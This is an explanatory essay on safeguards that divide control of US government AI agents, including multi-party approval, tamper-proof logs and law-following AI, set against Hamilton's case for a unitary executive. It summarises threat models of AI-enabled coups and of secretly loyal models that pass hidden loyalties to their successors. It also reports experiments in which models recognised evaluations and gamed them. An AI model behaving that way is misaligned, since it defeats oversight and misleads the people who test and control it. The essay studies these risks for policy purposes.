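# Institutional safeguards against one official directing government AI

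## How officials direct government AI, and what limited them before

Government AI means the AI systems that public bodies use to advise, decide or act, whether they bought or built them. In the United States, these range from chatbots that draft memos to AI agents, which carry out tasks in other computer systems with little step-by-step human direction. An official who commands enough agents can get a great deal done without asking many people to do it. Legal scholars and AI researchers have therefore begun to propose institutional safeguards, which divide control over government AI among several people or bodies so that one official cannot use it for an unlawful purpose alone and unnoticed.

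### From the official to the machine

A government AI system's behavior depends on the vendor's settings, standing instructions, access permissions and the request a user types. Different people control each of these.

The vendor limits how a model can be used before any official works with it. It trains the model to decline some requests, may add filters, and sells access on terms that forbid certain uses. Agencies bargain over those terms, sometimes bitterly. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece, recounts how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted their use for mass surveillance of US citizens and in lethal autonomous systems. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use any AI product it bought for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and removed the company's products from national security systems.

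Standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, are text that the software gives the model before every conversation or task. The person using the system may never see them. They might tell the model that it serves a benefits office, that it must cite the regulation behind each answer, and that it must not discuss a named person's case. Whoever administers the system writes them. Sometimes that is the staff of the agency's chief AI officer, a post that the Trump administration retained from the previous administration. Often it is a contractor. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed who developed the system.

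Almost anyone in the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) can also write instructions for its AI. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million personnel could now build their own AI assistants without writing code, have them perform multi-step tasks, and share them with their teams. A comptroller who builds such an agent writes standing instructions that it follows whenever a colleague uses it. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* describes similar features, custom GPTs and "reusable playbooks", in the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the department added in August 2026.

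Access permissions limit an agent even when the model fails to follow its standing instructions. The agent reads a database or changes a payment through an account, and if that account lacks permission, the database software rejects the attempt, whatever anyone has told the model. The office that owns the data and the staff who run the agency's computer security normally grant these permissions.

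When a user types a request, the model takes in the standing instructions, the request and any documents as one long text. It then produces either an answer or a proposed action, such as a search of a tax file. Ordinary software checks that the search is permitted, runs it and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. Nobody has to review the steps in between, though an agency can make the system pause until someone does.

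The political head of the agency has no fixed place in this chain but has authority over nearly everyone in it. A secretary can direct the AI office to rewrite the standing instructions, tell the data owner to open a database, and pressure the vendor when the contract comes up for renewal. This still requires several people to cooperate, and how many depends on who holds administrator rights. If one trusted aide can both edit the standing instructions and grant the permissions, the secretary and that aide are enough.

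### How much the federal government uses AI

AI use has grown fastest, or at least most visibly, at the Pentagon. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He put the comparable figure at the start of the second Trump administration at roughly 80,000. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also quotes him on plans to put the same class of models on the secret and top-secret networks.

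A day later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said up to 2 million people used the platform each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That conflicts with the figure of 1.7 million for everyone who had ever logged in. The department had already given the 1.7 million figure on 31 August, as Fortune (2026) reported, so it may have been out of date.

By mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the tool became available, personnel had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person. The average is about eleven sessions per agent, but a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions in a week, so many of the 103,000 probably ran only once or twice.

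In May 2026, an official counted over 3.4 million users across the government under discount deals that the General Services Administration, the central purchasing agency, had made with AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. This count may overlap with the Pentagon's figure.

An inventory of AI uses is a better guide to what the government's systems do than a count of users. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, published one in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up 105% from the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings, working from a larger count for 2024, puts the rise at 69%, and it has 41 agencies reporting rather than OMB's 56. About half of the listed uses, 1,818, had reached the pilot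 stage or been deployed, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Many entries are back-office tools, but the Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security listed 86 such uses. The Social Security Administration listed 17 that support service delivery and benefits processing. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. The inventory is self-reported and omits whatever agencies cannot publish. It also omits the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team the administration set up in 2025.

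### What human staff did without anyone planning it

Before AI agents, an order from the top of a department took effect only if subordinates carried it out, and they don't always do so. Some refuse, but more of them stall, ask for the order in writing, or send it to the lawyers. Occasionally one calls a reporter. Governments didn't hire civil servants or soldiers to resist orders in these ways, although the law protects some of this conduct.

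In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars give three reasons federal employees may refuse unlawful orders. The law protects employees who refuse, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and employees have their own moral and political commitments. The scholars add that the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib all became public because individual employees or officers spoke up. Delay by employees also gives courts time to step in. The scholars argue that AI agents would, by default, have none of these motives, which advocates of dividing control consider a dangerous loss.

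An unusually well-recorded test of such habits came when South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional right to demand that he lift martial law. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told the special forces commander, among others, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Before the order could be carried out, lawmakers voted 190 to 0, at about 1 a.m., to make that demand. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), which removed Yoon from office, the Court attributed the speed of the vote to ordinary people who resisted and to soldiers and police whose "passive performance of duties" slowed the operation.

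It is harder to establish who was passive and how much it mattered. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, gives the fullest list of names. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to enter Seoul's airspace, refused them three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would say clearly what the flights were for. Won puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, used the helicopters' radio transcript and found a hold of 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11. The two may be measuring different things, since the transcript shows the crews still preparing for take-off at 10:55. The time between the first refusal Won reports and the radio clearance is 25 minutes. By any of these figures, the refusals delayed the troops but did not keep them out.

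At least 280 special forces soldiers had arrived by 11:40 p.m., well over an hour before the vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so their conduct on the ground mattered at least as much as the delay in the air. They smashed windows and tried to clear the chamber, but they refrained from violence against civilians and backed down once lawmakers told them the result. Their commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, told prosecutors that the defence minister had phoned him at least ten times that day to press for troops, according to The Korea Times (2024). In *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon’s ‘warning martial law’ claim*, he attributes the absence of bloodshed to his soldiers' self-restraint. He has a motive to say this because he sent them there, but the Court's remark about passive performance is consistent with his account.

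Military lawyers objected as well. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the servers of the National Election Commission, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues told him this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. Won credits another legal officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, with keeping the Army's 1st Corps from sending troops. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) said that no servers left the commission because the unit's members "essentially refused orders", and that one counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop. The raid still went ahead, and the Court found that troops entered the commission without a warrant, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems.

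The best-known refusal is now in dispute. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, under orders to remove lawmakers, told follow-on troops to wait at Seogang Bridge. One special prosecutor judged his conduct passive or close to refusal, and so did not charge him. A second team of prosecutors indicted him in August 2026, Asia Business Daily reported in *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. They say he ordered his men to bring batons and blank ammunition and moved them towards the Assembly. According to Herald Business, they also say he relayed the first order to remove lawmakers and did not tell his troops to stand by until around 1 a.m., about when the vote took place. Cho says he thought the night's operation was an unannounced drill and held back on purpose. The same prosecutors charged the defence ministry's head of legal affairs with dereliction of duty for failing to give the minister the necessary legal advice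 that night.

The police chief, Jo Ji-ho, is another mixed case. His lawyer claims in Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ji-ho's Side* that he disobeyed the president three times, and Won agrees that he did not help with the arrest of lawmakers. But he also ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, and some members had to climb the wall to get in. The clearest refusal near the top came from Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, who ignored a direct call from Yoon to help with arrests. Several of the others carried out part of what Yoon wanted and stalled on the rest. The plan needed hundreds of people to act quickly and together, and too many of them delayed or refused.

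### The benefits order

In an invented American case, the benefits order, the head of an agency tells AI agents one evening to match tax records against travel records and suspend payments to 40,000 people by morning. The case assumes that the agents can read both sets of records and change the payment system, which is more access than they would need for the examples in the Agent Designer announcement (reports, memos and financial analysis). It also assumes that the agency head, or one loyal aide, controls the agents' standing instructions and permissions.

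With human staff, the order would have met several possible obstacles. The official in charge of the tax records might have refused to release them without written authority. At ten minutes a file, a hundred caseworkers would have needed more than eight working days to get through the 40,000 files, which the agents finish overnight. An agency lawyer would probably have asked whether the law allows the use of tax records for this purpose, and whether people must have notice before their payments stop. With that many people knowing about the order for more than a week, one of them might well have told a journalist or a member of Congress, and a court could have heard a challenge before most of the payments stopped. Staff might equally have done as they were told, and the same obstacles would have slowed a lawful order aimed at real fraud.

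### Four proposed safeguards

Proposals to replace these lost checks fall into four groups. The first is multi-party authorization, in which the system holds a high-stakes action until a set number of separate people have approved it. The second is an instruction log that officials cannot alter, which records who told the system what, when and under what authority, and what the system then did. The third is statutes and purchase terms that rule out certain uses in advance. The fourth is outside access for courts, Congress and inspectors general (watchdogs inside federal agencies who report to both the agency's head and Congress), so that they can examine the records afterwards and act on them.

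All four appear in some form in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the social effects of advanced AI. Forethought cites the South Korean refusals as part of its case. It suggests multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons, to make them harder to use against domestic opposition. It also calls for comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs classed as federal records, which agencies must by law keep until an approved schedule allows their disposal. It further proposes legislation on how agencies buy and deploy AI, automatic alerts to oversight bodies, and more capacity for Congress's auditors. The scholars writing in Lawfare raise many of the same ideas as open questions, including how far Congress can use its control of procurement to limit what these systems do, and whether their designers could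 make them comply automatically with congressional subpoenas.

Most safeguards against one official directing government AI have not been put into practice. Forethought describes democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force as "not on track to happen". The existing safeguards are largely rules that the executive branch wrote for itself. For example, National Archives guidance treats some AI prompts and outputs as federal records, and a Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons. The department could rescind that directive at any point.

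## The case for dividing control of government AI

The argument for these safeguards starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. "Even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could remove that dependence. By advanced AI, they mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking. They write that many researchers in 2025 thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

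### Three routes to control by a few people

The route closest to the benefits order is open loyalty, in which an agency or army replaces its staff with AI systems that put one leader's instructions above everything else. Forethought calls such systems "singularly loyal". Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since the public and the press will push for systems that follow the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to the obedience of the armed forces and can insist on it when the military buys the systems. The rules may also be incomplete. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military trains robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands AI systems with minimal legal checks, and the deployment goes ahead even though some officials resign.

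An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. Forethought thinks a company executive is most likely to arrange this. In its scenario, the executive has AI systems do the engineering, so that no human colleague sees it, and instructs each generation to build the same hidden loyalty into the next, until a government or army uses one of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic, easy to discover and very hard to build into a prominent model unnoticed, so the concern rests on a forecast that concealment will improve faster than detection. A second approver inside an agency would help little, because approvers see the action the system proposes, not how its maker trained it. Forethought relies instead on outside auditors with access to the training data, and on governments buying from several suppliers.

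Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. This would be dangerous even if government offices used no AI, because they could use it to hack military systems, develop weapons or find legal loopholes. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise and fewer companies can afford them. Companies also use new models internally for months before they release them. A company's chief executive, or a senior official on national-security grounds, might demand a version without restrictions or monitoring.

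Most of Forethought's scenarios end in a coup, including one in which combat robots surround the White House, but a short passage on democratic backsliding is more useful for a benefits agency. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers fully, or only against opponents. The benefits order requires only existing legal powers and cheap AI labor, not superhuman skill.

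### What Forethought would divide

Forethought's main rule for armed forces is that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests that small groups of autonomous weapons could each answer to a different junior officer, so that a general could command many of them only through the humans in between. Alternatively, a large force could act as one, but only after several people had approved its orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of aim and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. An appendix adds more tentative ideas, including a hard-coded off-switch and a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection.

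For civilian offices, the appendix proposes AI that complies with the law and the organization's procedures, follows only orders that fit the institution's official purpose, and does not work for the private or political benefit of an individual or party. Where a capability is too dangerous to release, auditors, legislators from several parties and others should get the same access as the head of state, or at least see the logs. Forethought also wants contracts that let the government and the AI company each veto especially dangerous uses, and considers them comparatively easy to arrange.

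A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these rules, as Forethought admits. Part of its answer is that governments cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on their own, but a government can drop the supplier instead, much as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A better answer is that many people who would abuse power are opportunists, and some will never start if they first have to dismantle a safeguard while others watch. This is a guess about motives, but a plausible one. If it is right, safeguards only have to be awkward to remove, not impossible.

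### The lawyers' version

The scholars writing in Lawfare have a similar worry, but theirs does not depend on robot armies. They believe many of the dangers could arise with AI that already exists or that companies are now building. Two of their four concerns are that the government would lose employees who refuse unlawful orders and employees who expose such orders. They add that officials who notice this may give their most controversial work to AI, because agencies will have to design it to keep secrets.

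Their third concern is that agents could finish a job before a judge has time to issue an injunction. The people harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government. In the benefits order, 40,000 people would learn of the decision from their bank balances. A judge could make the agency pay them back, but that would be too late for someone who had lost an apartment over missed rent.

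A fourth concern is attribution. People can usually find out whether someone who comes to their door is a federal officer. If an official ordered an AI agent to hack a political rival, there might be no evidence linking the hack to the government, let alone to that official.

None of the scholars opposes AI in government, and some want a great deal of it. They also accept that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction should constrain a president.

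Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would change the presidency even if every order were lawful. Whatever the law allows, a president cannot keep track of some three million civilian employees. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, fresh from the army, would sit at his desk saying "do this, do that" and nothing would happen. He regards this as a management problem that technology can solve.

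His solution is a presidential "oracle", an AI system trained on the president's speeches and public statements, weighted toward recent ones. White House staff would show the president samples of its decisions and feed his corrections back into it. Civil servants would have to clear their own decisions with the oracle. Agencies could also automate decisions in individual cases. Rozenshtein thinks it would already be simple to run every asylum application through a scoring model, which one president could tune to refuse everybody and the next could tune the other way.

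Goldsmith doubted that a machine could learn preferences that keep shifting. His example was a second strike on a boat in the Venezuela campaign, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. He also doubted that the government had the competence to build such a system within three to five years, and noted that presidents learn from arguments between agencies. Rozenshtein partly conceded the points about prominent cases and the timetable. He claimed only that AI could follow a president's wishes more closely than the present staff do, and that for people who study executive power even a 10 percent stronger presidency would be a very big deal.

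This complaint differs from the one about unlawful orders, because an approver who checks only whether an order is lawful would approve everything the oracle did. Goldsmith's best objection also applies here. He asked why closer presidential control of an AI that stays within the law should be called dictatorship, when voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein replied that, on another view, the democratic will is expressed through a balance between the president, Congress and career staff, and that he and Goldsmith were by then really arguing about presidential power in general. Alexander Hamilton's defense of a single executive, whom the public can hold responsible, is part of that argument too. The case for dividing control is much stronger against orders that break the law than against orders that civil servants merely dislike.

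### The agreement of all three branches

The American constitutional argument for dividing power predates concern about AI agents. *The Concurrence of Powers* (Loyola, 2020) takes it from a lecture by the federal judge Raymond Kethledge, who spoke of "the requirement that any particular act of coercion have the concurrence of three branches". Loyola traces the idea to "mixed government" in seventeenth-century England, where crown, aristocracy and commoners were supposed to govern by agreement. He argues that the framers of the US Constitution kept the need for agreement when they replaced the three social orders with three branches. He was criticizing the growth of federal agencies, which had gathered legislative and some judicial power in the president's hands.

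Under this principle, the benefits order would need a statute that allows the records match, a decision by the agency, and a court able to review that decision. A second signature from another agency official wouldn't be enough, because both signatures would come from the executive branch. The principle therefore supports judges' warrants and statutory limits more strongly than it supports multi-party authorization within one department.

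Loyola also gives a reason not to expect too much of the other branches. James Madison thought that each branch would check the others simply by defending its own powers. Loyola writes that, in practice, legislators and judges could not always tell what served their institution, and their personal interests often conflicted with the institution's.

### Testing the argument

The argument that Forethought and the Lawfare scholars share has four premises:

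1. Officials have needed many subordinates to carry out an unlawful order, and some subordinates have refused it, delayed it or made it public.
2. AI agents that replace those subordinates will do what the official in control tells them.
3. Courts, Congress and the press will not make up for the loss, because they will hear of the order too late or not at all.
4. The law can require the agreement of people whom the official does not control.

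If all four hold, the law should require that agreement, at least for high-stakes actions.

Subordinates have a mixed record of resisting unlawful orders. In South Korea some officers stalled while others obeyed, and the people who exposed My Lai and Abu Ghraib spoke up only after others had committed the abuses. Staff also resist lawful orders. Truman was complaining about ordinary ones, and Rozenshtein notes that General McClellan could ignore the orders Lincoln telegraphed to him. The Lawfare scholars leave open the question of when friction is essential to liberty. The history supports the modest claim that needing hundreds of people makes an unlawful plan slower and riskier for whoever orders it, which is all the case for dividing control requires.

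It is less certain that AI agents will obey, because they are trained to refuse some requests and they make mistakes. But random mistakes are not a safeguard, and refusal training works only if the model can recognize the request as unlawful. It probably couldn't in the benefits order, because an honest fraud unit might also match tax records against travel records. Whether this match is lawful depends on the statutes, the notice recipients got and perhaps the agency head's purpose, and little of that appears in the request. Forethought raises the same problem when it asks what an AI should do if it lacks the context to judge. It is therefore fair to assume that agents will obey orders that look routine, but less safe to assume that they would obey an order to shoot protesters.

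Courts and Congress would act too late to stop an overnight suspension of payments. They would have a better chance of stopping a slower harm, such as a biased asylum-scoring model, because lawyers would have months to notice the pattern and sue.

The independence of the new approvers is the weakest point. An approver whom the agency head appoints and can dismiss would witness an order but do little to stop it. Junior officers in Forethought's scheme have careers that depend on the general above them, and its several high-ranking approvers might all owe their posts to the same president. The Lawfare scholars point to mass firings of inspectors general and the politicization of the military's legal corps. They ask whether oversight bodies can see enough of the executive branch and still stay independent of the president, as the Supreme Court moves toward giving presidents fuller control of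 it. A judicial veto is attractive because no president can fire a federal judge, but judges would struggle to keep up with urgent orders. Even a dependent approver has some value, since a witness can resign or keep a copy of the order. Finding out whether approvers would actually refuse orders requires evidence from places that already use them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One remedy for AI agents that obey unlawful orders is to build agents that refuse them. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require their makers to design them to refuse illegal actions. The agents would not gain rights. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their users whenever the likely gain outweighs the risk of getting caught.

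Proponents of dividing control think it is needed most in government, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent. In one hypothetical case, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden, wanting to make an example of him, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, he can't sue it, because the civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff believed the note, so in a state with strong immunity from suit, he has nobody left to sue.

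O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can already read statutes and cases and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers don't need to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars had imagined them doing. A law-following agent would look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The Constitution, criminal law and basic tort law would matter most. The agent would not have to obey every minor rule, and it might sometimes take an action it judged legally risky. Agents would need a minimum score on a test of whether they follow the law before an agency could use them in sensitive roles.

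This check has advantages over a second approver. It works as fast as the agent does, it covers every action, including those too minor for anyone to review, and the agency head cannot fire it. In the benefits order, the agent might stop at midnight and ask what authority allows it to use the tax records.

The main criticism is that nobody can verify that an agent will keep following the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds the legal half of the proposal workable, since Spain and Britain already place duties on entities that are not legal persons, such as certain investment funds. The problem is the technical half. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable models recognized that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their behavior to pass. An agent could therefore do well on a legal test and break the law once oversight weakened, which Hernandez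 Delgado calls "performative compliance". The proposed remedies are tests that look for behavior that changes with the setting, changes to training, and monitoring after deployment. The experiments show that passing a test is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, though not that agents trained to follow the law would break it.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that followed the letter could satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. Following the spirit takes moral and social judgment, and the proposal had favored law over values partly to avoid disputes about such judgment. Both sides agree on much of this. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that today's training techniques frequently fail and guarantee nothing. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the idea made sense but that it was much less obvious how to implement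 it, and he doubted that Congress would have the will to require it.

Even a perfectly reliable agent would need someone to settle what the law is when lawyers disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own reading, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that sometimes reject his interpretation. If Congress couldn't, a president could obtain an opinion that the benefits order was lawful, and the law-following agents would carry it out.

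Letting judges decide the question carries the opposite danger. A single district judge could change the conduct of every such agent in the country with one ruling, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Forethought raises the same concern about any committee whose word AI systems treat as final. It says that if a supreme court baselessly claimed all the powers of government, the military would probably ignore the claim, but AI systems trained to defer to the court would not. Training AI to follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules gives them too much power, and letting it interpret the text alone invites loopholes. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the models and their rules on as many strange and contested cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

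Somebody must also control changes to the model. A test result applies only to the version tested, so anyone who can retrain the model, or swap it for one without the restrictions, can get around the test. Hernandez Delgado suggests that any major retraining could trigger a new review. Forethought's protections against insiders at AI companies would also help. Several people review all the code, separate teams handle separate stages of development, and staff keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places and regularly check the model against it. These measures divide control. Without them, an agency head with one loyal aide in the right job could replace the model overnight and still stop the 40,000 payments.

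## The case for a single chain of command

The opposing view is that one accountable official should direct an agency's AI and answer to the president, who answers to the voters through elections. The classic argument for a single executive is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, published on 15 March 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution.

### Hamilton's argument

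Hamilton wanted the executive to have energy, by which he meant the capacity to act quickly and firmly. He wrote that a feeble executive carries out the laws badly, and that a government that does so is a bad government, whatever it may be in theory. He thought energy depended first on unity, because decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch come more easily to one person than to several, and each additional person reduces them.

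A state can divide executive power in two ways. It can give two people equal power, as Rome did with its consuls, or name one head who needs a council's consent, as several American states did. A second approver for AI actions resembles the council. Hamilton admitted that his objections applied less strongly to a council than to equal magistrates, but he still gave them considerable weight. He warned that an "artful cabal" on the council could paralyze an administration, and that honest differences of opinion would be enough to make it slow and feeble.

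Hamilton also thought that some people oppose a measure only because they had no part in planning it, while others object when consulted and then stay opposed out of pride. He accepted this in a legislature, where haste often does more harm than good and opposition has to stop once a law passes. In the executive, he argued, disagreement gets in the way at every step until the work is finished.

One of Alexander Hamilton's main objections to a shared executive, in Federalist No. 70, was that it hides who is at fault. He thought censure mattered more than punishment in an elective office, because officials lose the public's trust far more often than they commit crimes. But people can censure an official only if they know who is responsible. New York's governor, for example, shared the power of appointment with a council. When a scandalous appointment came to light, the governor blamed the council,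 which blamed him for the nomination.

Hamilton also did not think a small council was safer than one person. He argued that a handful of people can combine behind a clever leader and have more influence together than any of them has alone. His example was the decemvirs, ten magistrates who usurped power in Rome. He wrote that a group protects liberty only if its numbers are "so great as to render combination difficult".

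Hamilton's reasoning supports the worry about replacing a large civil service and army with AI agents, but it also counts against the remedy of putting two or three approvers in place of the civil servants and soldiers.

### Elections, staff resistance and speed

The modern argument starts with the president's election. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court wrote that the Constitution requires "a President chosen by the entire Nation" to oversee the execution of the laws. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. If the president's election makes executive decisions legitimate, then a presidential AI oracle that shapes millions of those decisions looks like the fullest form of democratic accountability.

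Rozenshtein thinks this is a bad argument, but it has never been confined to one party. He told Goldsmith that Justice Elena Kagan had made a similar point in an article before Chief Justice John Roberts did. Goldsmith added that Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt had both tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy.

The case for a single chain of command is weaker when the AI does most of the deciding. In Rozenshtein's lecture, the system produces a presidential "opinion" on subjects the president may never have considered, such as wetlands permits and organic food labels. Voters can still blame the president for the result, but Hamilton's case depended on one person actually making the decision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, asks whether the Constitution obliges presidents to keep their own independent judgment. He notes that the Justice Department's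 Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill.

Elections also mean little if staff can defeat the winner's lawful policies. Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, says that career officials can "slow-roll" directives, misinterpret guidance and quietly resist, and that some don't know what the president wants. He doesn't measure how often any of this happens, but such resistance is plausible, because advocates of dividing control praise it in South Korea.

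Another argument for a single chain of command is speed. In a hypothetical scenario from Rozenshtein, a foreign military AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the eastern seaboard at 3:47 a.m. Within about a second, US Cyber Command's AI detects the probe, weighs its options and chooses a counterattack, under authority that people delegated to it in advance. Three minutes after the probe, it has disrupted the attacker's air defenses, communications and power grids. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and the president hears about it over breakfast. The system could not have struck back so fast if it had waited for a second person's approval.

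It could not have waited for the president either, and Rozenshtein tells the story as a warning. When machines have to respond in seconds, people make the real decision earlier, when they write the rules on what the machines may do, and several people have time to approve those rules. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described another possible check, in which one company's AI controls a military robot and a rival company's AI can shut it down. He meant this as a defense against secretly loyal systems, but it would also run at machine speed.

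A better argument for unity is that it makes clear whom to obey. Davidson admits that a government that automates its army decides, deliberately or not, whom the machines would support in a constitutional crisis. Choosing one commander is simple, whereas if the machines obey many humans, as Davidson would prefer, somebody must also decide who prevails when those humans disagree. But a president who planned to stay in office illegally would also choose a single commander.

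### Who makes the case now

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, put some of these ideas into an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. Seven priority projects are to have "single accountable leaders". He wrote that military AI is a race in which "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses to share data with the department's AI chief has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

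In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also said the department would use AI within the laws that govern it. These remarks show impatience with approval steps, but they don't defend single control because they concern how the department buys and fields AI, not who may command it.

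Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closer to such a defense in February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic. He told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so a company that adds its own policies on top is "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026). In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Formally Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

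Anthropic had said beforehand that, to the best of its knowledge, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had not affected a single government mission. This doesn't answer Michael's complaint, which was about who sets the limits, not how often they affect missions.

Michael's position is much narrower than Hamilton's. "We want guardrails," he said, as long as they suit military work, and he accepted the surveillance laws that Congress has passed. If Congress required two approvals before an AI agent could search Americans' tax records, Hamilton's objection to councils would still apply. But the rule would have the democratic origin that Michael asks for, whether or not the Supreme Court let Congress impose it on a president.

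Scholars are more hesitant than officials. Goldsmith put the case for unity to Rozenshtein as a series of questions, not a settled position. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer giving his personal views, predicts that presidents will have their own AI model and wants people to plan for it, which is not the same as recommending it. Saikrishna Prakash has long been a leading advocate of the unitary executive, the theory that the president alone controls the executive branch. More recently, he has warned of the growth of executive power and "a culture of presidential lawlessness", according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026).

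### What safeguards cost a lawful order

The drawbacks of safeguards are easiest to see when the benefits order is lawful. Suppose thieves have gained control of 40,000 benefit accounts. The agency finds out in the evening, the payments go out at six the next morning, and the law plainly allows the agency head to hold them. Safeguards against an unlawful order would also hinder this lawful one.

The most obvious drawback of requiring a second approver is delay. Thieves could get away with the money while an official waits for the approver to answer the phone. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm that approaches a base faster than people can react. An emergency override, which lets an official act without the normal approval and triggers a review afterwards, would reduce the delay if the agency head were willing to use it. Only working systems, such as those for surveillance warrants,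 can show how long approvers usually take.

An approval requirement also gives a veto to people nobody elected. For example, a president may have campaigned on stricter fraud checks that the approver, a career official, considers cruel to claimants. The official can block the checks by asking for more evidence until the deadline passes, and voters cannot remove him. A vendor with a veto would be even less accountable to voters.

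A plan is more likely to leak when more people know it. An approver has to understand the plan before he can approve it, and his deputy and lawyer may need to understand it too. Any of them could reveal it before it is carried out. With a log, nobody else need learn of the plan until the operation is over.

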